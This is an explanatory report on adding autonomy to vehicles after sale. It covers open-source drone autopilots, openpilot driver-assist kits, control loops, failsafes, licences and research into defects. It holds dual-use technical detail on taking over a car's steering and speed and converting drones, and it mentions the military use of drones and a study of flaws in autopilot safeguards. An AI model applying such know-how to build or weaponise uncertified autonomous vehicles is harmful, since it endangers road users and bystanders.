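# Autonomy added after sale: open-source autopilots, driver-assist kits, converted drones and the control of their spread

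## What it takes to add autonomy to a vehicle

An autonomy retrofit is hardware or software added to a vehicle after manufacture that lets the vehicle do part of its own steering, navigation or guidance. Some car owners mount a small box of cameras and processors behind the windscreen to steer the car along its lane. Drone hobbyists load free software onto a circuit board so that the aircraft can fly a survey pattern over a field. Soldiers convert drones in a similar way for combat. The manufacturer usually has no part in the retrofit and has never tested the modified vehicle.

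Much of the software is open source, meaning its developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone read, change and share it. The two projects that matter most for what follows are openpilot, driver-assistance software for cars from the American company comma.ai, and ArduPilot, an autopilot for drones, boats and other machines. An autopilot is software that keeps a vehicle stable and takes it along a set route or to a set position.

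Anyone can copy an open-source program and modify it. A modified copy maintained by someone other than the original developers is called a fork. Many forks last only until a volunteer has written a fix and sent it back to the main project. Others continue for years with their own features and users, and the original developers have no say over what goes into them. According to *An Overview of the Drone Open-Source Ecosystem* (Glossner, Murphy and Iancu, 2021), permissive licences such as MIT and Apache generally let companies build modified versions into commercial products, while stricter licences such as AGPL require people to release their modifications. Neither kind of licence limits what people may use the program for.

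The platform is the vehicle itself (car, drone, boat or ground robot), without the software that controls it. The distinction is useful because the same software often runs on very different platforms. Glossner and colleagues give the example of PX4, another open-source autopilot, which works on multicopters, fixed-wing aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and underwater craft.

### Sensing, deciding and acting

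A vehicle that steers itself repeats a short cycle. Sensors measure its motion and sometimes its surroundings. A computer compares the measurements with a goal and calculates a command. Motors carry out the command, and the sensors measure the result. The vehicle's "decision" is just the computer's calculation, which may be a few lines of arithmetic or a large neural network.

When a camera frame shows a car 30 centimetres left of the centre of its lane, the program computes a slight turn to the right and the steering motor applies it. The next frame might show the car 29 centimetres left of centre. If the program repeats this cycle twenty times a second, a car travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) moves 1.5 metres per cycle. If something interrupts the cycle for one second, the car covers 30 metres on an old command or none.

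Road engineers divide up driving in a similar way. Their usual reference is a standard from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers), *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines the "dynamic driving task" as steering, controlling speed, watching the road and preparing responses, carrying out those responses, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. The task excludes choosing the destination and departure time, so a car could do all of the driving in this sense while a person still decided where it went.

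An outsider can supply most of what a vehicle needs to sense and decide. Cameras and capable processors are cheap and small; comma.ai's current device, which contains both, costs $999. The ability to act is harder to add because the steering, brakes, throttle and motors are part of the vehicle. A computer can command them only through an electronic connection called an actuation interface.

Recent cars have such a connection because their factory driver-assist features need one. Lane keeping has to nudge the steering, and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car in front, has to work the accelerator and brakes. Both do so by sending messages over the data network that links the car's computers. In its documentation for *opendbc*, the open-source code that reads and writes these messages, comma.ai estimates that most cars since 2016 have steering, accelerator and brakes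 that a computer can operate, and it describes its own hardware as a replacement for the built-in lane-keeping and cruise features. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication 汽车商业评论, likewise says that the kit works through sensors, controllers and actuators the car already has and does not make an ordinary car driverless.

### Three abilities that share a name

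SAE International discourages the word "autonomous" altogether, with good reason. Robotics researchers originally used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but people later began using it for nearly any automation. The word is still common, and in practice it covers at least three abilities with very different requirements.

Holding stable is the most basic ability. A drone needs gyroscopes, accelerometers and a fast control loop to stay level in a gust, but it does not need position data. Following a route also requires a position, usually from satellite navigation, and a list of points to visit. A drone with only this ability will fly into a crane that stands between two of those points. Perceiving and choosing means that the software detects and classifies objects around the vehicle and picks a path or an action in response. This takes cameras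 or radar, much more computing, and usually a neural network trained on a lot of data.

How much each ability matters depends on the vehicle. A car needs hardly any help to stay upright. Route-following alone would be useless, since ordinary satellite positions can be wrong by several metres, more than the width of a lane, and other people are using the road. So a retrofit for cars has to start with perception, the hardest of the three. An error of a few metres seldom matters in open sky, and a drone can do a lot of useful work without perception. This is one reason hobbyists had dependable self-flying aircraft well before anyone sold a decent steering kit for cars.

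### The SAE levels, and Level 2 in particular

For road vehicles, SAE International sorts automation into six levels according to how the person and the system divide the driving task.

- Level 0: the driver does everything, perhaps with momentary help such as automatic emergency braking. Conventional cruise control belongs here too, because it holds a speed without responding to traffic.
- Level 1: the system handles either steering or speed.
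- Level 2: the system handles both at once, and the driver supervises.
- Level 3: the system does the whole driving task in limited conditions, and a person must take over when it issues a request.
- Level 4: the system does the whole task in limited conditions and can bring the car to safety without anyone's help.
- Level 5: the system can drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could.

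According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), carmakers have sold Level 2 systems since the mid-2010s and a few Level 3 systems since 2021, Level 4 exists mainly as taxi and ride-hailing services in certain cities, and nobody sells a Level 5 vehicle. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, uses the same levels in its proposed rules. The levels may change, since the international edition, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision.

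Aftermarket kits for cars operate at Level 2, where the system steers and controls speed together while the human driver must supervise throughout. Under SAE International's definition, the control must be sustained, meaning that it continues through events such as a car cutting in, and it applies only within the conditions for which the maker designed the feature, such as motorways with visible lane markings. The system must also disengage at once when the driver wants it to.

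Everything else falls to the driver, who decides when it is appropriate to switch the feature on or off, watches both the road and the system, corrects the system's errors, and takes over the entire task immediately when necessary. The driver must supervise because a Level 2 feature detects only part of what happens on the road. According to the standard, there are "some events that it is not capable of recognizing or responding to". The system may give no warning of such an event, because it can only warn about events it has noticed. SAE (2022) tells drivers in a one-page public chart, "You must constantly supervise these support features".

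The levels describe the roles of the driver and the system, though people often misread them as a scale of quality. A kit that runs for hours without a correction is still at Level 2 if its design relies on a supervising driver, and a driver who has stopped paying attention is still the driver under the taxonomy. The level applies to whichever feature is running at the moment, so the same car may be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in a car park. The feature's manufacturer determines its level. That is the carmaker for a factory system and the kit's maker for a retrofit, while for a fork it might be a few volunteers.

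### What does not count as a retrofit

A factory option can give a car the same abilities as a retrofit, but the carmaker chose the option's parts and tested them together. The option also falls under the car's certification, the formal step by which a regulator or the maker declares that a vehicle meets the safety rules. A software update from the carmaker can add steering functions years after the sale, as a retrofit can, but it comes from the firm that designed the brakes and steering, has the internal documents and remains responsible for the car. The developer of a retrofit has to work out much of how these systems behave without those documents.

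Under remote control, a person elsewhere does the sensing and deciding, and the vehicle only acts. SAE International states that "Remote driving is not driving automation", but the two share an actuation interface. One of the example programs in *opendbc* lets a person drive a car with a joystick, using the same commands that openpilot sends. The steering motor responds to those commands in the same way whether they come from a person or a neural network.

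Many machines combine remote control with partial automation. The pilot of a hobby drone, for example, steers it by radio while onboard software keeps it level.

### Three vehicles

Suppose that somebody with a modest budget wants to add autonomy to a recent car, an old car and a hobby quadcopter.

Recent cars have electronic steering and adaptive cruise control. In *Supported Cars*, comma.ai lists 332 cars that work with openpilot. The company says the software uses a car's existing steering, accelerator and brake interfaces, and cannot control a car that lacks any of them. The owner of a listed car plugs in a device and a cable, and the car gains lane-centring and, in some cases, new speed control. Much depends on what the factory fitted. A Honda Civic from 2016 to 2018 qualifies only with the Honda Sensing package, whereas every Civic from 2019 to 2021 qualifies. On a Honda Accord from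 2023 to 2025, openpilot steers while the car's own cruise control controls speed, so the resulting Level 2 system combines retrofitted and factory equipment.

An old car, such as a 1990s saloon, has a cable from pedal to throttle, hydraulic steering and no adaptive cruise. Its owner could buy the same driver-assist device and download the same software as the owner of a newer car. The device could detect the lane and compute a sensible steering command, but the car would have no motors to carry it out. The owner would have to fit motors to turn the steering column and work the pedals, and make sure that a human could always overpower them. This is mechanical engineering work in which a mistake could kill someone, and free software does little to shorten it.

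The quadcopter is the easiest of the three to automate. It normally steers only by changing the speeds of its four propellers. Speeding up all four makes it climb, and speeding up the pair on one side tilts it towards the other. No human can balance four motors by hand, so every quadcopter carries a flight controller, a small board with motion sensors that adjusts the motor speeds hundreds of times a second. The actuation interface is therefore already complete when the drone is made. If the board can run an open-source autopilot, a satellite receiver and new software are enough for route-following. Perception still requires a camera, more computing power and far better software. A drone whose maker has locked the board is harder to convert, although an owner can often replace the board.

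### How far the interface decides the matter

The same program in the same box can therefore do very different things on different vehicles, even among the 332 cars. According to *Supported Cars*, openpilot can centre a Hyundai Elantra from 2021 to 2023 in its lane at any speed, but on an Elantra from 2017 or 2018 it does so only from 32 mph. Newer models sometimes have a higher threshold. For the Chrysler Pacifica, it is 9 mph on the 2017 and 2018 models and 39 mph on the 2019 and 2020 models. 汽车商业评论 reports that how much the software can control varies by model, and that on some cars it cannot control speed or braking.

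Outsiders must also be able to use the interface. The cars on comma.ai's list all pass their messages over a type of network called a CAN bus. Most BMW, Mercedes and Land Rover vehicles use another type, FlexRay, which the company has no immediate plans to support. The list includes the Toyota Sienna minivan from 2018 to 2020 but not from 2021 onwards, because Toyota introduced message authentication, a check that lets a car's computers discard commands from a source they cannot verify. The newer Sienna has good electronic steering, so a carmaker can evidently fit an actuation interface and still prevent outsiders from using it, at least until someone finds a way around the restriction.

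The interface limits what software can add, and software with poor perception may fall well short of that limit. Somebody also has to adapt the program to each model by working out what that car's messages mean. In *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles* (2026), comma.ai tells owners that with a modern car and some programming skills they can likely add support themselves. The company sells the hardware, so its claim may be optimistic, but most of the support for new cars does come from users.

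Vehicles differ greatly in how open they are to additions. Their makers have some control over that, but anyone can copy the software for free and fork it. This raises the questions of how easily outsiders can add autonomy to vehicles that never had it, and whether anyone can control the spread of the software that lets them do so.

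## How open-source autopilots work

The quadcopter's owner needed little more than a satellite receiver and free software to make it fly a route. Much of that software comes from four projects. ArduPilot and PX4 are complete autopilots. Betaflight and INAV, both forks of an older hobby program called Cleanflight, have narrower purposes. Betaflight's developers focus on quick, precise response to a human pilot, which makes it popular for racing drones. INAV adds navigation, so an aircraft running it can hold its position, follow waypoints and return home.

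### Boards, messages and simulators

The flight controller that runs an autopilot usually has motion sensors, a barometer and a compass, with connectors for motors, a radio and a satellite receiver. The best-known design is Pixhawk, an open standard that several companies use to build boards. Buyers have many other options. ArduPilot's *Copter-4.7.0 released!*, the notes for a 2026 version, lists more than a hundred board-related changes, several of them from accounts named after manufacturers.

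The operator plans the trip on a ground station, a program on a laptop or tablet. QGroundControl works with both PX4 and ArduPilot, though ArduPilot users more often choose Mission Planner. In QGroundControl, the user can draw a polygon on a map and the program fills it with parallel survey lines, as Glossner and colleagues describe.

The board and the ground station communicate through MAVLink, a format for short messages that Lorenz Meier, then a student in Zurich, released in early 2009. Version 2 adds only 12 bytes to each message, so it suits slow radio links. One network can hold up to 255 vehicles, ground stations and other systems. A drone continuously broadcasts its position across the network, and lost readings are not resent, whereas a mission goes to one named recipient and lost messages are resent. According to MAVLink's *Protocol Overview*, every message carries a checksum to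 detect accidental damage and can carry a signature to guard against tampering. PX4's developers adopted the standard form of signing only in version 1.18, according to the release notes.

Because ArduPilot and PX4 share this format, a programmer can write software that sends "go to this point" without knowing how the vehicle's motors work. This makes autonomy retrofits easier because the people adding new abilities don't also have to work on the code that keeps the vehicle upright.

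Developers can also run the same flight code on an ordinary computer, connected to a simulated vehicle with artificial sensor readings and physics, so a beginner can crash a simulated boat repeatedly at no cost. ArduPilot's developers run automated tests on every change to the code.

### From position to motor command

An autopilot steers through nested control loops, where each loop's output is the target for the next. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* shows the sequence for a multicopter. Suppose wind has pushed a quadcopter 4 metres south of the point where it should hover. The numbers below are illustrative.

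1. **Position.** The program multiplies the 4-metre error by a fixed number, called a gain. With a gain of 1 per second, the result is a target velocity of 4 m/s north. A speed limit applies, or a drone 400 metres away would get a target of 400 m/s.
2. **Velocity.** The drone is moving north at 2 m/s, so it is 2 m/s too slow. With a gain of 1.5, the program computes a target acceleration of 3 m/s².
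3. **Attitude.** A quadcopter accelerates sideways by leaning. To reach 3 m/s² without losing height, it must lean 17 degrees (the angle whose tangent is 3 divided by 9.81) and produce about 5% more thrust than in a hover. It now leans 7 degrees, so the error is 10 degrees, and a gain of 6 turns that into a target rotation rate of 60 degrees per second.
4. **Rotation rate and motors.** The gyroscopes measure 40 degrees per second. The program computes the twisting force needed to make up the difference, then speeds up the rear propellers and slows the front ones.

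The sequence then repeats. On Pixhawk boards, the attitude calculation runs 400 times a second, according to ArduPilot's *Copter Attitude Control*. The inner loops must run fast because a gust can tip a drone in a fraction of a second, while its position changes much more slowly.

Flight modes differ in where the pilot's input enters this chain. In one common ArduPilot mode, the pilot uses the sticks to set the lean angle and climb rate, and software handles the rest of the chain. In a mission, the software takes its targets from the stored list of points, without pilot input.

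Because the motors' thrust is limited, PX4 provides the required vertical thrust first and uses what remains for sideways movement. If staying up takes 80% of maximum thrust, sideways thrust can reach 60%, because the two combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle.

An aeroplane needs a different outer loop. Raising the nose gains height but loses speed, while opening the throttle tends to increase both, so if a controller handled height and speed separately, its corrections to one would keep disturbing the other. PX4 instead uses the throttle to control the total of kinetic and potential energy, and the pitch angle to control the split between them. An aircraft that slows from 20 to 15 m/s could in principle gain about 9 metres of height.

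### A survey boat corrects its heading

Some of these loops just multiply an error by a gain. Others, including PX4's velocity and rotation-rate loops, use the PID law, which has three terms:

u = KP·e + KI·∫e dt + KD·(de/dt)

Here *e* is the error (target minus measurement), *u* is the command, and the three K values are gains. The proportional term depends on the present error, the integral term on the error accumulated so far, and the derivative term on how fast the error is changing.

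For example, a small boat might map a harbour floor by running straight lines due east, a heading of 90 degrees. At the start of a line it points to 70 degrees. The command is a rudder angle, and the gains are KP = 0.8, KI = 0.02 per second and KD = 1.5 seconds. These values are invented, and a real boat would need its own.

| Moment | Error | Accumulated error | Change in error | P | I | D | Rudder to the right |
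|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20° | 0 | 0 | 16.0° | 0 | 0 | 16.0° |
| 4 seconds later | 8° | 61 degree-seconds | −4° per second | 6.4° | 1.2° | −6.0° | 1.6° |
| Settled, with a side wind | 0° | 150 degree-seconds | 0 | 0 | 3.0° | 0 | 3.0° |

After four seconds the boat is still 8 degrees off, but the rudder is almost straight. The boat is turning at 4 degrees per second and would reach the right heading in two seconds, so the derivative term cancels most of the proportional term. Without the derivative term, the boat would swing past east and have to turn back.

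In the last row, a side wind pushes the bow to the left, and holding the heading takes a constant 3 degrees of rudder. The proportional term alone could supply those 3 degrees only if the boat stayed 3.75 degrees off course, since 0.8 × 3.75 = 3. The integral term keeps growing until it provides the whole 3 degrees and the error reaches zero. With these gains, the remaining error halves about every 28 seconds.

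The integral term can also grow too large when the boat can't turn. If someone holds the boat against a dock for a minute while it points 20 degrees off its target, the accumulated error reaches 1,200 degree-seconds, enough for 24 degrees of rudder on its own, and the boat lurches when released. Engineers call this windup, and PX4's controllers limit the integral term to prevent it. The derivative term magnifies measurement noise, so PX4 filters that term.

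According to a copy of the Cleanflight manual on juju.nz, too little P gain makes a drone slow to stabilise, too much makes it shake rapidly, and too much I gain makes it oscillate more slowly. The right gains also depend on airspeed. A rudder or wing flap produces less force at low speed, and at half the airspeed an aeroplane's control surfaces must move four times as far to get the same turning force. PX4 makes that adjustment automatically when the aircraft has an airspeed sensor.

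For the boat, an outer loop would compute the target heading. If the boat drifted left of its survey line, the program would set a heading slightly right of east until the boat was back on the line.

### Estimating position

All of this requires the autopilot to have a good estimate of the vehicle's position and motion, which no single sensor provides. Accelerometers respond quickly, but their errors accumulate. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² puts the estimated position 90 metres out after a minute. Satellite receivers do not drift in this way, but their readings are noisy and arrive late.

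PX4 and ArduPilot both do sensor fusion with an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the vehicle's motion from the gyroscopes and accelerometers and then corrects the prediction with other measurements, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. Suppose the filter predicts that a boat is 100 metres along its line, with a typical error of 2 metres, and the satellite receiver gives 103 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. The squares of the errors are 4 and 1, so the correction gets a weight of 4/(4+1), or 0.8. The new estimate is 100 + 0.8 × 3 = 102.4 metres, with a typical error of about 0.9 metres, smaller than that of either source.

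According to PX4's documentation, the main filter estimates 24 quantities, including position, velocity, orientation, wind and sensor errors. It stores recent readings to match late satellite measurements to the right moment. By default, it requires at least six satellites and an estimated horizontal error under 3 metres, sustained for ten seconds.

A board with two motion sensors and two compasses can run four filters at once, one for each pairing, and use the one whose data are most consistent. This helps when a sensor sticks or jumps, but not when the satellite position is already wrong at startup. The software then has nothing to compare the position with, so the operator has to notice that the map shows the vehicle in the wrong place.

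### Failsafes

A failsafe is an automatic response to a fault. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* covers low battery, lost radio control, a lost link to the ground station, a poor position estimate, and a breach of the geofence, which is a virtual boundary around the permitted area. The possible responses, from mild to severe, are a warning, holding position, returning home, landing, stopping the motors, and "flight termination", which shuts down all the controllers and can release a parachute. When two faults occur together, the vehicle takes the more severe response. It usually holds for a few seconds before responding so that the operator can step in.

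A low-battery failsafe with a fixed threshold triggers too late for a drone far from home and too early for one overhead, so PX4 can also compare the remaining flight time with the time needed to return. For an ordinary battery, this works only if the owner has entered the battery's capacity, a setting that is blank by default. If it stays blank, the drone neither returns on the basis of flight time nor gives a warning, and only the fixed threshold protects it.

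A geofence responds only after the vehicle has crossed the boundary, and a drone flying at 12 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² needs another 24 metres to stop. The development version of PX4 therefore adds a second boundary inside the first.

Owners choose most of these responses themselves. The software supplies the mechanism, and how well it protects anyone depends on whoever set it up.

### One codebase for aircraft, rovers, boats and submarines

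The estimator, the mission list, the messages, the logs and most failsafe triggers are much the same in aircraft and boats. In ArduPilot, a common layer of code also handles the differences between circuit boards, so the steering software does not need to change when the board does. ArduPilot's *Rover-4.6.0 released!* shows that the developers released version 4.6.0 for planes, helicopters, rovers and boats together. Version 4.7.0 also supports submarines.

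The software a new vehicle needs depends on how unusual the vehicle is. A multicopter with an odd arrangement of propellers mainly needs a new mixing rule, which turns a command such as "roll left" into individual motor speeds. ArduPilot's *Copter Motors Library* covers over 22 arrangements behind one interface, and the higher-level code stays the same. An aircraft that takes off vertically and then flies on wings can reuse two existing sets of controllers. PX4 runs its multicopter controllers in hovering flight and its fixed-wing controllers in winged flight, and for most designs it runs parts of both during the transition.

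A new type of vehicle takes more work. Developers have to write control loops that suit its motion, tune the gains, and define what each mode does. For example, "hold" means hovering for a quadcopter and circling for an aeroplane. A submarine cannot receive satellite signals under water, so it needs another way to find its position.

Amateur projects discussed on ArduPilot's user forum include robot mowers, a snow plough and a cheap home-built submarine. Someone building a mower still has to fit motors and set up the steering, but the free ArduPilot software handles the rest.

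### From a hobby forum to an industry

ArduPilot began among model-aircraft enthusiasts. In 2007 Jordi Muñoz wrote a program to stabilise a radio-controlled helicopter on an Arduino, a cheap circuit board for hobbyists, and Chris Anderson founded the online forum DIY Drones. The first version of ArduPilot, which they released in 2009, supported only aeroplanes and found the horizon by comparing the temperature of the sky with that of the ground.

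PX4 followed in 2012. In 2013 the PX4 and ArduPilot teams launched the Pixhawk board with 3D Robotics, Anderson and Muñoz's company. Both projects joined a new foundation, Dronecode, in 2014, but ArduPilot left in 2016. *ArduPilotの歴史*, a history of the project on the Japanese trade site drone.jp, attributes the departure to 3D Robotics' withdrawal from hardware and, in part, to ArduPilot's licence.

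By then companies were building products on both. Dronecode counted more than 17,900 code changes across all its projects in 2025, from over 650 contributors and 99 organisations. The software also gained military users, and Ukraine used ArduPilot in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian air bases. In May 2026 Dronecode started a working group on MAVLink-M, an extension of the message format for defence and dual-use systems. Two months later, engineers from 14 companies completed seven working integrations in a two-day event, according to Dronecode's *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026).

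### Licences, maintainers and money

ArduPilot's developers publish it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), version 3 or later. A company that sells drones with a modified ArduPilot must offer buyers its modified source code under the same licence. For consumer products, the seller must also provide what an owner needs to install a changed version, so it cannot lock the board to its own software. Someone who modifies the program but never distributes it has none of these obligations. Betaflight and INAV are also under the GPL.

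PX4's permissive BSD licence lets companies keep their changes secret if they preserve the copyright notice. Many still contribute to the project, probably because a private fork takes more work to maintain with each new PX4 release.

The licences differ less in practice than their terms suggest. A company that uses ArduPilot can keep its own software secret by running it on a second computer that sends commands to the autopilot in MAVLink, whose libraries generally carry the permissive MIT licence. The GPL normally does not cover that software if it is a separate program from the autopilot.

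Volunteers and paid developers maintain ArduPilot under a code of conduct that bars them from helping to weaponise it. Partner companies and donors fund the project, which belongs to a non-profit, Software in the Public Interest. Dronecode, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts PX4 and holds its trademarks. Member companies support Dronecode, and the recent joiners come from Shenzhen, Herzliya and Istanbul. Many of the developers work for such companies. The most active contributor to Dronecode's projects in 2025 worked at Auterion, the firm that Meier founded, although the next two had no affiliation. Betaflight and INAV depend mainly on volunteers.

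### What these programs leave out

None of the four recognises objects. A boat running ArduPilot can hold its line to within a metre or two, but the program cannot distinguish a swimmer from a buoy. Some vehicles carry distance sensors, and the autopilot can stop or steer round whatever they detect, but it receives only the distance. Even this is hard to do well, and the ArduPilot developers removed one avoidance feature from the standard 4.7.0 release for multicopters, saying it "never worked well".

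Recognition usually happens on a companion computer, a small separate machine such as a Raspberry Pi or an Nvidia Jetson. It runs a neural network on camera images, works out where the vehicle should go, and sends the result to the autopilot as an ordinary command. *Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Jagannath, Jagannath and colleagues, 2020) describes drones as already able to follow set paths and return home, and looks to machine learning for further autonomy. A neural network can now also run on the flight controller itself, through an experimental option in PX4 version 1.17, but it does the work of the control loops and does not interpret images.

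An autopilot also does not check whether a mission is sensible, so the vehicle follows any route that does not break a limit someone has entered.

### What research on defects finds

Many people have read and flown this code, but it still has plenty of errors. Researchers traditionally look for them by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs and watching for failures. Fuzzing is good at finding crashes but less good at finding logic flaws, where the software keeps running normally while the vehicle does the wrong thing. An earlier tool, PGFuzz (2021), can catch some of these flaws, but only after experts have written formal rules for correct behaviour.

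Liang, Li and colleagues used language models to search PX4 and ArduPilot for logic flaws (*Mission (Im)Possible*, October 2026). In an initial trial, none of four models found a known flaw when given the complete source files around it, but GPT-5.4 found it in all three attempts when given only the relevant pieces of code.

The researchers therefore built a database that traces what each MAVLink command affects. One AI agent read these traces and proposed possible flaws, a second wrote a test for each and ran it in a simulator, and a third compared the flight log with the prediction. The first agent made 428 proposals. The system set aside 235 because a simulator could not settle them (they involved cameras, winches and the like), and rejected 46 of the others after testing. Two human experts went through the remaining 147 and threw out 40 false alarms. With two duplicates merged, that left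 105 flaws that nobody had reported before:

- 57 in how the software handles commands, such as accepting impossible values or silently ignoring part of an instruction;
- 29 in which two parts of the program held conflicting information;
- 11 departures from the MAVLink specification;
- 8 failures to apply a safeguard.

In one PX4 case, an operator who paused a mission saw the mode change to "hold" while the drone flew on towards its next point. In another, a drone between two no-fly zones moved back and forth, because the correction for leaving one carried it into the other. PX4 could also continue a mission through a no-fly zone that the operator had added during the flight. According to PX4's documentation for the development version, uploading new zones triggers a new check of the mission, the step that Liang and colleagues found unreliable.

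All the tests took place in simulation, and the paper gives no estimate of how often a real operator would meet any of the 105 flaws. Some need an input that few people would enter, such as a circular fence with a negative radius. The total is probably well above 105, because the 235 proposals that the simulator could not settle remain open and the search did not cover sensor drivers or low-level controllers.

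Because different vehicles share one codebase, a flaw in mission handling can affect a survey boat, a mower and a delivery drone, and a single correction can repair all three. But a correction in the main project reaches a fork only when the fork's maintainer copies it across.

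## How aftermarket driver assistance takes over a car's steering and speed

A driver-assist kit for cars has to recognise lanes and other vehicles, which ArduPilot and PX4 do not. The best-known system from an outside company that does this is openpilot, made by comma.ai, which George Hotz founded in 2015. The company planned to sell a finished kit in 2016 but cancelled it after federal regulators ordered it to provide safety information. A month later, it released the software as open source.

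Comma.ai's current device, the $999 comma four, needs no subscription for the driving features. In late 2026 the company counted more than 30,000 cars on the road with one of its devices and 414.6 million miles driven by users, which it says puts it second to Tesla in hands-free miles. In October 2020 it had counted 25 million miles. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) reported over 10,000 openpilot users and more than 100 million miles, so most of the growth is recent if those figures were up to date. The company advertises over 350 compatible models from 27 brands, although its detailed list has 332. Calculating a crash rate from the mileage would require knowing how much of the distance openpilot was steering.

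### One moment on a motorway

Suppose a car with a comma four is travelling at 30 m/s as the road bends gently to the left, with a lorry some way ahead. Two cameras face the road, one narrow and one wide-angle, and capture images 20 times a second. According to kvynlim's *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, a vision network processes the images, and a second network, the driving policy, uses the results to work out where the car should go. Another program turns that plan into steering and speed commands 100 times a second, so each plan is used for about five commands.

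Engineers have traditionally divided the work of driving among separate modules that detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path. In *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device* (2022), an early outside analysis of openpilot, Chen, Tang and colleagues attributed its success to replacing these modules with one network that turns camera images into a path. They had to reconstruct the training process because comma.ai had not published it.

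Openpilot predicts lane lines and road edges only to display them on the car's screen and does not steer by them, according to *openpilot 0.11*, comma.ai's notes for a March 2026 release. Its policy network instead works from the past two seconds of driving. Openpilot does keep its estimate of the vehicle ahead as a fallback for controlling speed.

A car following a bend with a radius of 900 metres at 30 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² (speed squared divided by radius). On some cars, openpilot commands a steering angle. With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a typical steering ratio of 15 to 1, the steering wheel has to turn about 2.6 degrees. On other cars, openpilot commands a torque, which is how hard the steering motor should turn the steering, and has to work out how much torque produces the required turn.

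The steering motor responds to commands with a delay. If the delay is 0.2 seconds, a car moving at 108 km/h travels 6 metres before a command takes effect, so the software has to steer for a point further along the road. The delay differs from car to car, and openpilot has estimated it for each car during driving since version 0.10, released in August 2025.

Older versions of openpilot relied more on conventional control programs. *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety Using Multiple Simulation Modalities* (2024) examined a version in which the network supplied a path and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and an optimiser and PID controllers then computed the steering, throttle and brake commands. Comma.ai has since moved most of the planning into the network.

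The driver sets a maximum speed, and openpilot holds it unless a vehicle ahead is close enough to require slowing down. The maximum can be as high as 90 mph on any road, according to 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026), a Chinese news report. In an optional "Experimental mode", openpilot's neural network also plans the speed. Comma.ai's documentation warns that openpilot does not detect speed limits, traffic signs or traffic lights.

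The finished command then travels over the car's data network to the computers that run the steering and engine, which have their own limits programmed by the carmaker. A Toyota's steering unit, for instance, does not respond to a torque request outside its permitted range.

A slower program could use the same interface but would have trouble with the timing. Walford (2026) reports in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude But Still Ain't Waymo* that three researchers let leading language models drive a rented Toyota Corolla round a cone course in a car park, and that the car moved in short lurches.

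### Learning from other people's driving

The obvious way to train a driving network is to have it predict the steering angle from recordings of people driving. Hotz, who blogs as geohot, wrote in *Imitation Learning* (2023) that when comma.ai tried this, the car drove for perhaps ten seconds, then drifted to one side of the lane. Human drivers seldom drift that far, so the recordings contain few examples of recovery, and each small error puts the car in a situation slightly less like those in the recordings.

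The first version of openpilot corrected the drift with a second network that located the lane lines:

steering = f_steer(image) − α × mean(f_lane(image))

Here f_steer is the imitated steering angle, f_lane gives the positions of the left and right lines relative to the car, and α sets the strength of the correction. When the car is centred in its lane, the lines might be at −1.8 and +1.8 metres, which average to zero. If the car drifts 0.3 metres to the right, the lines are at −2.1 and +1.5 metres, which average to −0.3 metres. With an α of 2 degrees per metre, the formula adds 0.6 degrees of steering to the left.

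Steering by lane lines worked only where the lines were clear. "Lane line" also has no exact definition, so the company had trouble producing correct answers to train on. In 2021 it began shipping models that did not rely on lane lines, trained in a simulator built from real footage. The simulator altered recorded images to look as though the car had moved sideways, and the network practised steering back. But the altered images had telltale flaws, and a network could use them to work out the right answer without learning to drive better. The simulator also handled only small changes in speed, so models were poor at choosing a sensible motorway speed.

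Version 0.11 replaced this simulator with a "world model", a neural network with 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that generates video of what the cameras would record after a given steering or speed command. Comma.ai trained it on 2.5 million minutes of video from users' cars, or nearly five years of continuous driving. Even at a constant 70 mph, that would be less than 1% of the miles the company reports.

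The driving policy then practises inside the generated video. At each step it issues a command, the world model generates the next frames, and the same model proposes the action that would bring the car back to good driving. The world model can do this because during training it also receives frames from a moment in the future, which give it an end point to steer towards. Comma.ai adds random delays and errors to the commands so that the policy learns to cope with imperfect cars. The company reports better speed choice and quicker reactions around parked cars. It also found that users of its test version now drove mostly in Experimental mode, which suggests that they like the new model but does not show whether it is safer.

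comma.ai can use data from users' cars to retrain its model and send everyone the new version. 汽车商业评论 reports that openpilot uploads some driving data by default and that owners can turn this off. Owners who want to contribute can also use Firehose Mode, which comma.ai promotes in its notes for *openpilot 0.10.3*.

The most recent openpilot release, 0.11.2, came out on 23 October 2026. The release notes focus mostly on training methods, but a September 2026 post on the company's blog attributes most of the improvement in driving over the years to finding and fixing ordinary bugs. In 2017, for example, openpilot drifted to the right, and the company had no simulation tests that could have shown why.

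### Limits on what the software may command

Comma.ai's *Safety* page sets two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. For the second requirement, the company follows the international standards ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control. Under the published steering limit, the strongest permitted command takes 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 metre sideways.

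The strongest permitted steering command produces a sideways acceleration of about 2.5 m/s². A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.7-metre lane has 0.95 metres to spare on each side, so if a fault produced that command, the wheels would reach the line in just under 0.9 seconds. A driver with both hands on the wheel might correct the steering in time. Comma.ai sells the device as a "hands-off, eyes-on" system, and a driver whose hands are in their lap has very little time to react.

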